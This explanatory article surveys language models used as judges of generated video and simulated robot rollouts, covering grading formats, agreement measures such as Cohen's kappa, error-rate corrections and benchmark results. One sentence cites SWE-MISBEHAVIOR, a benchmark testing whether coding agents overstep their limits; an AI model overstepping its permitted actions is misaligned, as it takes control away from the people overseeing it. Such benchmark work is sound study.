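# GPT-4-class language models as judges of generated video and simulated outcomes: their reliability, and the risks of a single closed judge

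## What is a model judge, and what does it see?

A model judge is a language model prompted to grade the output of another AI system. The output may be an essay, a picture, a video clip or the record of a robot trying to pick up a bottle. The grade may be a number, a preference between two candidates, or a pass or fail. Much of this grading happens in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. To benchmark video generators, researchers give each one the same written requests and grade the resulting clips. Since 2023, they have commonly used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, or one of its relatives or successors to do the grading.

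The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang et al., 2024) describes judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J takes one or more candidates C and returns a result R. A research group can train a model specifically to judge, but video benchmarks more often use an existing general-purpose model and turn it into a judge with only a prompt.

### Why benchmark builders use judges

A coding benchmark can grade submissions more or less automatically by running them against unit tests, which are small programs that compare the code's output with the correct output. Diao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VibeVideoBench* that no such test exists for a video. Their benchmark asks AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks with software tools) to write code that renders a finished film with sound. Ordinary programs can check the file's resolution, frame rate and length, and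 whether it has an audible soundtrack, but they can't check whether Mario visibly grows after he touches the mushroom, as one task about a video-game level requires.

Older automatic measures can fail in odd ways. VBench, an established test suite for video generators, scores actions with a recogniser that looks for the named action in the frames. In *CodingVBench*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared VBench's scores for two videos of "baby waking up". The video drawn by a coding agent scored zero, although the baby wakes and stretches, while the one from a video generator scored one, although the baby stays asleep.

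*A Survey of AI-Generated Video Evaluation* (Liu, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) calls human assessment the most reliable approach, but it takes a lot of work. The 239 tasks of *VibeVideoBench* require 11.1 hours of finished video from each system, and Diao and colleagues compared nine systems. One person checking everything would have to watch close to 100 hours of video and make roughly 100,000 pass-or-fail decisions, before anyone gave a second opinion.

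Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, give the same reason for replacing human raters of chatbots, and add that a model judge can explain its grade. These explanations deserve some suspicion. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and preferred the first, saying it was more detailed and covered more ground. When the researchers swapped the order, GPT-4 preferred the other answer and gave the same reason.

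### From GPT-4 to GPT-6

That 2023 work was the first systematic test of the practice. Zheng and colleagues gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. This is a strong result, but the study tested only written answers.

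Researchers soon extended the method to pictures using OpenAI's GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks* (2023) tested it as a judge of image descriptions, generated images and altered images, and reported promising agreement with people but some weakness in grading visual clarity. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) were less optimistic in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, which tested eleven models on material from 14 datasets. (An MLLM is a multimodal large language model, which takes in images or sound as well as text.) GPT-4V came closest to the human annotators, but it was much better at choosing between two answers than at scoring a single answer or ranking a batch. In 2025 Pu and colleagues extended these tests to video and audio with the benchmark *Judge Anything*, according to *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*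 (2026).

"GPT-4-class" is a convenient label for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4V, GPT-4o, and models of similar ability from 2023 and 2024. New benchmarks use later models. *CodingVBench* (November 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as its main judge and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 as its second. *Coda-DaVinci* (2026) and *Code2Video-Compass* (2026), two works on making video with code, use Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the latter adds Qwen3.8-Max and MiMo-V2.6-Pro as cross-checks. Diao and colleagues use GPT-5.6 Sol for part of the judging.

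These judges are not always the strongest models available. *VibeVideoBench* also ranks models on the quality of the videos they delivered, and GPT-5.6 Sol came eighth of nine and Gemini 3.8 Flash came last. However, judging a video and making one are different skills, and a benchmark that needs hundreds of thousands of verdicts presumably has to consider price.

The GPT, Claude and Gemini models are closed judges, meaning that outsiders can use them only through the owner's service and cannot keep a copy. With an open judge, anyone can download and store the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and rerun the model unchanged. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one such model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to score videos of robots. The difference matters to anyone who wants to repeat a measurement, because a closed model can change between versions. Zheng and colleagues warned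 in 2023 that future versions of GPT-4 might not reproduce their example verdicts.

### Three ways to ask for a verdict

The simplest format is a score for one output. The judge in *Coda-DaVinci* returns an integer from 1 to 5 for each of four qualities, such as physical plausibility. It is instructed to give a 3 only for mixed results, not to express uncertainty. Such rules are meant to stop judges from bunching their scores. Chen and colleagues found that the Gemini model of the time put most of its scores near 4 and seldom gave a 1 or a 2. *Sci-VBench* (2026), a benchmark of science videos, describes in writing what each of the five grades means.

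In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives two outputs for the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie, so it doesn't have to apply an absolute scale consistently. Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise results if the judge model changes. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of systems. Nine systems make 36 pairs for every task, and eighteen make 153.

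Rubric checks instead break the question into smaller ones. A rubric is a written list of requirements, and each check is one pass-or-fail question drawn from it. Tasks in *VibeVideoBench* have about 54 checks on average. Each check quotes the requirement it tests, and the judge must answer pass, fail, unknown or not applicable and give the time in the video where the evidence appears. The result depends heavily on how the benchmark combines these answers. The Mario task, for example, has 59 checks. A video in which Mario fails to grow can pass the other 58 and score 98%, but the whole run fails under the benchmark's strict rule because growing is a core requirement.

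Any of these formats can include a reference, meaning a correct answer or an example of good performance to compare against. In Zheng and colleagues' mathematics test, adding a reference solution to the prompt reduced the number of trials in which GPT-4 accepted wrong answers from 14 of 20 to 3 of 20, even though GPT-4 had written that solution itself beforehand. Generated video often lacks a true reference because many different clips could satisfy the same request. *Sci-VBench* instead uses a written guide to the concept and the expected sequence of events. Diao and colleagues have no reference video and write the correct content into each check.

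### One clip, from file to verdict

Suppose a generator has produced a seven-second clip for the request "hit the bullseye", and the judge works as in *CodingVBench*. A program first takes eight evenly spaced frames, including the first and the last, so the frames are one second apart. It then shrinks each frame so that its longer side has at most 448 pixels, and attaches its timestamp.

It then sends the frames to the judge with the request and the instructions. Zhu and colleagues ask the judge whether the requested objects are present, whether the action happens, and whether any stated relations in space or time hold. When contact defines the action, the video must show that contact. For example, a video of an archer hitting a bullseye must show the arrow reaching it, not just the archer and the target.

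The judge replies in text that another program has to turn into data, so the instructions require a fixed format. Zheng and colleagues had the judge put its final letter or number inside double square brackets. Shang and colleagues ask in one task for a line with the word "answer" followed by 0 or 1, and in another for a structured record with a score and a reason for each quality. The program searches for the required pattern and either discards the surrounding prose or stores it for later inspection. In one of the 2023 tests, GPT-3.5 and the first Claude model broke the required format in up to 3.8% of cases, while GPT-4 never did.

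An arrow's flight could fall entirely between two of the eight frames, and gaps like this cause some of the errors that judges make. Other benchmarks sample more densely. *Anti-Prompt* (2026), which concerns protecting photographs from being turned into video, takes four frames per second and has the judge list observations tied to numbered frames before it gives any score. *VGI-Bench* (2026) first gives its judge two frames per second for an overall grade. The judge then works through the clip at four frames per second in overlapping windows of ten frames, checking the rubric and flagging any moments that look suspicious. The program resamples those moments at eight frames per second, and the judge repeats the same checks. This catches more but requires many more calls to the model for every clip.

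Liu and colleagues sort the common faults in generated video into six types. A single frame may be enough to reveal a distorted hand, a blurred picture or an object that the request never mentioned, but a judge needs several frames to detect a lack of motion, a dog that changes colour halfway through, or many breaches of physics.

### Frames, whole films and written descriptions

A judge that receives only frames cannot assess sound. This mattered little while generators produced silent clips, but OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 produce sound with the picture. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Omni-Judge* that earlier model judges dealt almost exclusively with silent video. As their judge they used Qwen3-Omni, a model that takes text, pictures and sound together, and they gave it only the inputs each question required. It received the soundtrack alone when judging the appeal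 of the audio, and all three inputs when judging overall coherence. In one example, the request described a girl at a computer in a Scandinavian bedroom. The judge's written reasoning covered the plants and the desk, matched the sound of typing to the girl's work, and concluded that the text, pictures and sound agreed.

Diao and colleagues use both arrangements. Two of their three judging panels receive the full video with sound. In the third, GPT-5.6 Sol does the visual checks from sampled frames and Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash does the audio checks, so only models that can process audio answer questions about sound.

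Even a model that accepts full video may process only a few frames of each second. Liang and colleagues report that Qwen3-Omni was trained at low frame rates to save computation, and they suspect that this is why it missed brief flickers and small mismatches between sound and lips.

A text-only judge sees no images or video, only an answer, a transcript or a caption that another model has written. Chen and colleagues tested this approach by taking the image away from GPT-4V. Ties aside, GPT-4V matched human choices between two answers 87.8% of the time with a detailed written description of the image and 86.8% of the time with no visual information at all. The description did help with scores, raising their correlation with human ratings from 0.299 to 0.435.

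The choices barely depended on the picture, probably because the candidates were mostly written answers about an image, and a reader can often pick the better of two answers from the text alone. A judge of generated video has to grade the picture itself, and if it works from a caption, it has only the details that the captioning model described.

### Simulated outcomes

Judges also grade simulated outcomes, which are a model's predictions of what an action would cause, made without observing the real result. These outcomes come in two kinds.

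The first is video from a world model, which predicts the next observations, often as video, from past observations and an action. Robotics researchers use world models to test a policy, the program that chooses a robot's movements, without running it on a real robot. The policy picks an action, the world model generates what the camera would show, and the policy uses that picture to pick its next action. This repeats until the run ends. A rollout is one complete run of a policy or an agent, in the world or in a simulation.

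A judge then has to decide whether the simulated robot succeeded. Shang and colleagues give the judge ten images, five from a recording of the task done correctly and five from the rollout. A run fails if the robot uses the wrong arm or if its final frame differs significantly from the final frame of the recording. The judge must overlook warped objects and shifting colours, because these count as flaws in the world model's rendering. This instruction is hard to apply, since a squashed bottle might be a rendering flaw or a bottle that the gripper has crushed. Even a judge that reads the frames perfectly can assess only what the video shows. If the world model wrongly predicts a firm grip where a real robot would have dropped the bottle, an accurate judge will report a success.

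The second kind is a tool result that a language model has invented. For example, an agent may call a booking system to cancel a hotel booking. In an emulated environment, neither the hotel nor the booking system exists. A second language model reads the agent's request and writes the reply that a real system might have sent. The builder doesn't have to program the tool, and a reckless agent can do no damage. The judge gets a transcript, so it can be a text-only model. But the invented reply may confirm the cancellation of a booking that never appeared earlier in the transcript, and there is no real booking record to check it against.

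## How is a judge's agreement with people measured?

To test a judge, researchers have people grade a sample of the same outputs and then compare the two sets of grades. Different methods of comparison can give very different impressions of the same judge.

### Raw agreement and error rates

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the people give the same verdict. It depends heavily on how often the right answer is "pass". Zhu and colleagues had three annotators label 239 videos drawn by coding agents, and 230 completed the request. A program that accepted every video would agree with the annotators 96.2% of the time, while GPT-6.1 Sol, the benchmark's main judge, agreed 95.4% of the time.

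Counting the two kinds of mistake separately is useful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that the judge calls successes, and the false negative rate is the share of real successes that it calls failures. Sol rejected only 1.3% of the coding agents' completed videos, but it accepted eight of the nine that failed. It was therefore unreliable at finding failures in that set, which the 95.4% does not show. Nine failures are too few to estimate the FPR precisely. Sol accepted 37.5% of the 32 failures among 120 clips from an ordinary video generator.

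### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters kept their own pass rates but assigned passes at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value is worse than chance.

Suppose two judges each pass 94% of 1,000 rubric checks and agree on 94.6% of them. By chance, both would pass a check 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of the time and both would fail it 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of the time, so p_e is 0.887. Kappa is then (0.946 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.52. It is this low because the judges often disagree about which checks fail. Each fails 60 checks, but only 33 of these are the same, so when one judge reports a failure, the other agrees only 55% of the time. Two of the judging panels used by Diao and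 colleagues had similar results, agreeing on 94.6% of checks with a kappa of 0.54.

Kappa depends on the mix of passes and failures as well as on raw agreement. If the two judges had each passed half of the checks, the same 94.6% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.89. By the usual convention, a kappa above 0.8 is strong and one between 0.6 and 0.8 is moderate.

This sensitivity can also make kappa misleadingly low. If two raters each flag one video in a hundred, but not the same one, they agree on 98 videos and have a kappa of −0.01. *AdversaBench* (2026), a study of prompts that make language models fail, attributes the name of this "high-agreement, low-κ paradox" to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, found that several judges had kappas near or below zero on rare violations despite high raw agreement.

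Human annotators can also agree on most videos and still have a low kappa when few of the videos fail. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, annotators agreed on 92% to 96% of the coding agents' videos, but their Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) was only 0.34 to 0.42. The same annotators reached 0.72 on the video generator's clips, which failed more often. A kappa of 0.4 can therefore mean a poor judge or a test with hardly any failures, so kappas from two benchmarks are hard to compare unless their pass rates are similar.

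### Kappa deflation

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call the gap between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation". They ran 21 judges on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions introduced in 2023. On a 100-point scale, every judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than its raw agreement. GPT-4o agreed with people 83.2% of the time and had a kappa of 0.451. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 21, agreed 84.9% of the time and had a kappa of 0.511.

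Chance agreement explains only a small part of the gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. The human voters could choose A, B or a tie. If these three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. That is a difference of about 7 points, while the gap is at least 34.

Ties probably account for most of the rest. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, so a judge that seldom recognises ties loses points only on kappa. The results on RewardBench, a test where one answer is always correct, fit this explanation. The average gap there was about 10 points, close to the 9 that the formula predicts for two equally common labels. The paper also says that balanced labels raise chance agreement, when in fact they lower it.

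The meaning of a figure such as "85% agreement with humans" depends on whether the researchers removed ties, which are the comparisons people found hardest to decide.

### Agreement on scores

When a judge scores videos from 1 to 5, counting only exact matches is too strict, because a 4 is a much smaller miss than a 1 if people gave a 5. Researchers usually report a correlation instead. Pearson's r is the covariance of the judge's scores and the human scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, fall on a rising straight line. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation applied to the ranks of the scores. Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between the two sets of scores, so 0 means perfect agreement and large misses count most.

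These measures can disagree about which judge is better. Suppose people score four videos 2, 3, 3 and 4. A lenient judge gives them 3, 4, 4 and 5. Both correlations are a perfect 1, but every score is a point too high, so the mean squared error is 1. A second judge gives every video a 3. Its mean squared error is only 0.5, even though it doesn't distinguish the best video from the worst. Its correlations are undefined because its scores never vary. Spearman's ρ also depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge that ranks the videos correctly gets a 1 whether its best and worst scores differ by four points or a tenth of a point.

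*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example, though it compares two judges instead of a judge and a person. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same 2,000 written answers from 0 to 10. Their scores were within one point of each other 91.4% of the time, but Spearman's ρ was only 0.658. Most of the answers were presumably similar in quality, so small differences in score were enough to change their order.

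### Single videos and whole systems

Item-level agreement is how closely a judge's verdicts on single videos, pairs or rollouts match people's. System-level agreement is how closely its ranking of whole systems matches theirs. A judge can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, the combined panels in *VibeVideoBench* ranked nine systems almost exactly as people did (ρ = 0.98), but chose the same video as people in only 73% of pairs.

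This is possible because averaging over many tasks cancels out most of the judge's random errors. Suppose that system A's videos are always 0.2 points better than system B's, and that the judge's score for each video has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. On a single task, the judge will score A's video higher only about 58% of the time. Over 200 tasks, A will have the higher average more than 99% of the time.

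Averaging scores over many videos reduces the judge's errors only if those errors are independent. It does not remove an error in the same direction on every video. If the judge scores all systems too low by the same amount, their ranking is unaffected. If it scores one system's style too low, the ranking may be wrong, and adding more videos will make the wrong ranking look more certain.

The older automatic recognisers in VBench showed such a bias when Zhu and colleagues ran them on videos that two coding models had made for the same 120 requests. People found that 95.8% of GPT-6 Astra's videos and 96.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's completed the request, but the recognisers accepted only 87.5% and 59.2%, respectively. Opus's plainer drawing style probably explains much of the gap, and testing more requests would not have closed it.

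A judge can also rank systems well without agreeing closely with people on individual answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had 13 judges mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions, and measured item-level agreement with Scott's π, which is similar to kappa. Mistral 7B, a small open model, reached only 0.66, and a program that only checked whether the response contained the reference answer reached 0.64. Both still ranked the nine models almost perfectly (ρ = 0.98 and 0.99), about as well as GPT-4 Turbo. Some judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers nevertheless gave a model an overall score more than 10 points away from the human one. When systems differ widely in ability, even a crude judge can put them in order. ρ is also a coarse measure with only nine systems, since swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers it from 1 to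 0.983.

Differences between tasks can similarly inflate a judge's measured agreement with people. If a benchmark pools all its videos into one correlation, a judge can score well by giving lower ratings to harder tasks, even if it can't distinguish better from worse attempts at the same task. *StudioBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make films, therefore also calculates the correlation within each task. It records a zero from both the judge and the human raters for each of 41 missing films. These zeros raise any correlation that includes them, because the judge and the raters automatically agree on them.

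A leaderboard needs good system-level agreement, but discarding bad clips one at a time requires good item-level agreement. A high ρ across systems is no evidence of good item-level agreement.

### People as the yardstick

For most questions about a generated video, the only available standard is what people see in it, and people disagree. A judge's agreement with people should therefore be compared with how often people agree with each other. An 80% agreement rate would be very good on MT-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues found that two people agreed 81% of the time, but bad on the trivia answers in Thakur and colleagues' study, where annotators matched their own majority vote 98.5% of the time.

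Researchers often combine several people's labels by majority vote. This gives a more reliable label, but it can make a judge look better than a person who is equally accurate. Suppose three annotators and a judge are each right 90% of the time, independently of one another. Any two annotators agree 82% of the time, while the judge agrees with the annotators' majority 88% of the time. The judge's figure is higher only because the majority is right 97% of the time, more often than a single annotator.

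A fairer comparison would also measure each person against the majority, excluding that person's own vote. Including it raises the person's agreement in this example to 91%, which makes the judge look worse than a person. *StudioBench* avoids this in its within-task comparison by comparing one rater with the average of the other two. It compares the judge with the average of all three, which is still a slightly more stable target.

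Other researchers have the raters discuss or review their disagreements until they settle on one label, a process called adjudication. *FrontierVideo* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that produce videos, plans to calculate the kappa between raters before adjudication, then use the settled labels to measure the judge's rates of false passes and false rejections. The order matters because after adjudication the raters agree perfectly by construction, and the labels no longer show which failures were obvious and which were disputed.

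The human raters and the judge may also see different evidence. In *FrontierVideo*, both see the same evidence, which tests whether the judge interprets it as a person would. In *CodingVBench*, the annotators watched the full videos, while the judge had eight frames. Comparing the judge with their labels therefore also reveals errors caused by missing frames, which matter as much to anyone who uses the scores as errors of interpretation do.

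### How errors distort a success rate

Benchmarks usually report the share of outputs that the judge passed. If the judge makes mistakes, this differs from the true success rate p in a predictable way:

observed rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes (1 minus the false negative rate). The table uses a TPR of 0.66 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.10, which *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on a robot world model, measured for GPT-5 on real robot clips.

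| Real successes per 100 rollouts | Successes recognised | Failures passed by mistake | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 | 9.5 | 13% |
| 20 | 13.2 | 8.0 | 21% |
| 50 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 38% |
| 80 | 52.8 | 2.0 | 55% |

This judge misses a third of the successes, but it still overstates the success rate of weak policies. Its two kinds of error balance at a true rate of about 23%, so the observed rate is too high below that point and too low above it. At a true rate of 5%, about three quarters of the reported successes are false, even with an FPR of only 10%. The judge also multiplies any real improvement by TPR − FPR, here 0.56, so a policy that improves by 10 points appears to improve by less than 6.

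If a judge misses few real successes, its errors mostly inflate the success rate. *GroundedDream* (2026), a study of training robots inside a world model, used a trained classifier as its judge instead of a language model. The classifier recognised 268 of 276 real successes but also passed some failures, so it estimated a success rate of 58.4% when the true rate was 55.2%.

### Correcting the estimate

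Solving the formula for p gives a correction:

p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The estimator corrects an observed 38% to (0.38 − 0.10) / 0.56 = 50%, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. To estimate the two error rates, a benchmark must have a calibration set of outputs labelled by both people and the judge.

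The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because the error rates are estimates too. For n judged outputs, and a calibration set with m₁ real successes and m₀ real failures, its variance is approximately:

[ observed × (1 − observed) / n + (1 − p)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / m₀ + p² × TPR × (1 − TPR) / m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

The first term comes from the limited number of judged outputs, and the other two come from the limited calibration set. The division makes all three terms larger, and much larger if the judge is poor.

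If a judge marks 38 of 100 rollouts as successes when the true success rate is 50%, the ordinary 95% interval runs from about 28% to 48% and misses the true rate. Correcting the estimate with a calibration set of 50 successes and 50 failures gives 50%, plus or minus 22 points. Judging an unlimited number of rollouts would narrow the margin only to 14 points, because the calibration set stays the same size. If people had labelled 100 of the rollouts directly instead of using the judge, the margin would have been 10 points.

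The correction removes the bias, but a mediocre judge may not save any human work. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, a judge that is equally good at recognising successes and failures must get at least about 85% of each right before it can beat direct human labelling on the same labelling budget. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

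### When the correction fails

The correction still works if the new outputs succeed more or less often than those in the calibration set. It requires only that the judge's error rates stay the same. Those rates can easily differ between the systems a benchmark compares.

Suppose two policies both succeed half the time, but the judge recognises 66% of one policy's successes and only 50% of the other's. With a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.10 for both, the observed success rates are 38% and 30%. If the benchmark corrects both using the 66% figure, it gets 50% and 36%. The correction widens the gap from 8 points to 14, even though the policies are equally good.

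Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case with real data. Mistral Large judged answers to biology exam questions from the small language models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded a tie. The judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones.

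Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better. Fiedler got better results with PPI++, a method that starts from human labels on each model's own answers and uses the judge to refine the estimate. Its estimate had Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 5. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each system and making weaker claims where it is low or differs between systems.

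Judges of simulated outcomes face the same difficulty, and error rates measured on real footage may not hold for generated footage. In *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged videos from two world models, each covering 50 rollouts that had really succeeded. It marked 18 as successes in one model's videos and none in the other's. Some of these misses are probably the fault of the world models, since a generated video may never show the success. The formula cannot separate those misses from the judge's own errors. For the model with no recognised successes, TPR − FPR is slightly below zero, so the formula cannot give a usable correction.

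## How well do judges agree with people about generated video?

In 2025, GPT-4o rated the look of generated pictures much as people did, but it was far less reliable on motion. Judges in 2026 can rank whole systems almost exactly as people do, but they still disagree with people about a quarter of the time on which of two videos is better.

### The GPT-4o period

*Video-Bench* (2025) used GPT-4o to score clips from seven video generators. Each generator made three clips for each of 419 prompts, and ten annotators supplied four scores per clip, for a total of 35,196 scores. The annotators and GPT-4o used the same written guidelines.

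When simply asked for a score, GPT-4o tended to give every clip the same middling grade, so the researchers changed the method in two ways. To score visual quality, they showed GPT-4o several clips made from the same prompt, letting it use the others as a reference. To score the match to the prompt, they had GPT-4o first describe the clip. GPT-4o-mini, which received only text, then wrote questions about details the description might have missed or got wrong. GPT-4o looked at the clip again and answered the questions before giving a score.

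With these changes, the judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 to 0.75 with human scores for picture quality, aesthetics and all five measures of match to the prompt. The correlation was lower for motion (0.51) and consistency over time (0.40), though the 0.40 is doubtful because another table in the same paper gives 0.53. Older automatic measures, such as image-text matching models, had correlations of 0.26 to 0.55 on the same clips.

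The researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can give partial credit for near misses on a scale. Alpha averaged 0.52 between people, 0.50 between the judge and people, and 0.41 between people and GPT-4o without the two changes. The judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. This is a modest standard, because an alpha of 0.52 means that people differed a good deal about the same clips. The judge's own scores also varied, and in three identical runs on picture quality, only 67% of the clips got the same score every time.

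*Video-Bench* argues that when the judge and people disagree, the judge is more objective and accurate. It points out that some annotators reward an attractive clip even if it ignores the prompt. That is a fair criticism of the human scores, but it doesn't show that the judge was right, and the study has no third standard to check both against.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *UVE*. For each of 15 aspects of quality, the judge saw two videos and decided whether the first was better, the second was better, both were good or both were bad. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 50.2% of the time, while other people agreed with them 88.0% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the eleven models in this test, with 54.6%.

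The table sets the two studies side by side, using the aspects that correspond most closely.

| Aspect | *Video-Bench*: judge with people (alpha) | *Video-Bench*: people with people (alpha) | *UVE*: GPT-4o | *UVE*: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | 0.54 | 0.55 | 71.4% | 91.3% |
| Technical picture quality | 0.61 | 0.63 | 54.3% | 92.0% |
| Consistency over time | 0.48 | 0.57 | 38.9% | 90.0% |
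| Motion | 0.48 | 0.57 | 31.8% | 78.7% |
| Match to the prompt | 0.50 | 0.47 | 58.9% | 88.0% |

Both studies found that GPT-4o was weaker at judging change over time than at judging how the picture looks. It scored 31.8% on whether motion looks natural, which is not far above guessing. But it also scored only 41.0% on malformed bodies and objects, such as a person with three eyes, which a single frame can reveal, so difficulty with time doesn't fully explain its errors.

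Wang and colleagues also ran some of the models without any frames, and the models did poorly, so a judge can't do well on *UVE* from the text alone. By contrast, GPT-4V had earlier chosen between written answers almost as well without the image as with it.

Even in this period, ranking generators was easier than judging pairs of videos. Wang and colleagues had Qwen2-VL-72B, an open model, rate videos from four generators. It correctly rated the two newer generators well above the two older ones, but it reversed the order of the newer two.

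### A lean towards calling videos normal

*VF-EVAL* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, a successor to GPT-4o, with yes-or-no questions about faults in generated videos, such as whether a video violated common sense. GPT-4.1 recognised 39.7% of the faults in visual quality and 24.0% of the violations of common sense or physics. People recognised about 84% of each.

The correct answer was "yes" every time, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't measure how often a judge raises a false alarm. It does show a strong lean towards calling generated videos normal, since even random answers would have scored 50%.

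GPT-4.1 did better when it was told that a video had a fault and had to identify the fault in a multiple-choice question. It was right 56.0% of the time for visual quality and 49.6% for common sense and physics, where guessing would score 25%. It may have detected some faults without rating them serious enough to report. Some of the improvement could also come from the wording of the options, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may contain clues.

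Newer judges still have this lean. In *CodingVBench*, GPT-6.1 Sol passed more than a third of the failed clips from a video generator.

### Why GPT-4 reached 97% without watching anything

GPT-4 had reached much higher agreement in a video benchmark two years earlier, but there it was marking written answers. In *AutoEval-Video*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) wrote 327 questions about YouTube videos, collected free-text answers from vision models and people, and had GPT-4 mark them. For each question, they gave GPT-4 a separate set of marking rules, about 300 words long on average, that described what happens in the video and what a correct answer must contain.

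A separate group of annotators tested these rules by writing answers meant to trick GPT-4 into marking them wrongly. The first group then revised the rules, and the two groups repeated the process until the second ran out of ideas, usually after about three rounds. On a sample of 200 answers, GPT-4 agreed with the joint decision of three human experts 97.0% of the time, while a single expert agreed with that decision 97.5% of the time.

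Much of this agreement came from the rules. Agreement fell to 91.5% with the first drafts of the rules, before the attacks, and to 87.0% with one general prompt for all questions. The difference was larger on 50 answers written by GPT-4V, whose mistakes were harder to spot. Agreement on those answers was 69.5% with the general prompt and 96.6% with the finished rules.

GPT-4V, from the same model family, was also tested on answering the questions from the videos themselves. It got 32.2% right with 16 frames per video and 22.2% with eight, while people got 72.8%. A model family can apparently be excellent at grading answers about videos but poor at interpreting the videos.

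The method in *AutoEval-Video* cost about $28 per question and relies on annotators knowing each video's content in advance. For a generated video, they can write down what it should contain, but a person or a model still has to watch it to check that it does.

### Nine judges on the same 80 videos

*RULER-Bench* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gave detailed questions to judges that had to look at the video. It tests whether video generators follow rules that the prompt leaves unstated. For example, if the prompt asks for water to be poured into one arm of a U-shaped tube, the levels in the two arms should end up equal. GPT-5 drafted a checklist of questions for each task from the expected outcome, and human annotators corrected it. The judge answers each question with "good", "medium" or "bad".

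Choosing between judges based on evidence requires testing them on the same material. In December 2025, He and colleagues had people and nine models answer the same 813 checklist questions about 80 videos.

| Judge | Same answer as people | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 85.1% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 80.0% | 0.73 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 (ByteDance) | 76.3% | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 73.7% | 0.60 |
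| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 72.8% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 72.1% | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 70.4% | 0.54 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 68.2% | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 67.3% | 0.51 |

Newer models were not always better judges. The older o3 beat GPT-5, and GPT-4o beat four models released after it. The small differences in the middle of the table deserve little weight, because the 813 questions come from only 80 videos and a judge that misreads a video may get several questions about it wrong.

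Doubao came third on exact matches but last on correlation, possibly because it chose the most common answer too readily.

### Nine systems, three panels and a blind human vote

The fullest recent test is *VibeVideoBench* (Diao et al., October 2026), which compared judges with people at both levels. Nine coding agents from six companies attempted 239 tasks, ranging from eight-second clips to films of about 15 minutes, with an hour for each task. The 2,151 attempts produced 1,927 playable videos, and three judging panels assessed every one without knowing which agent had made it.

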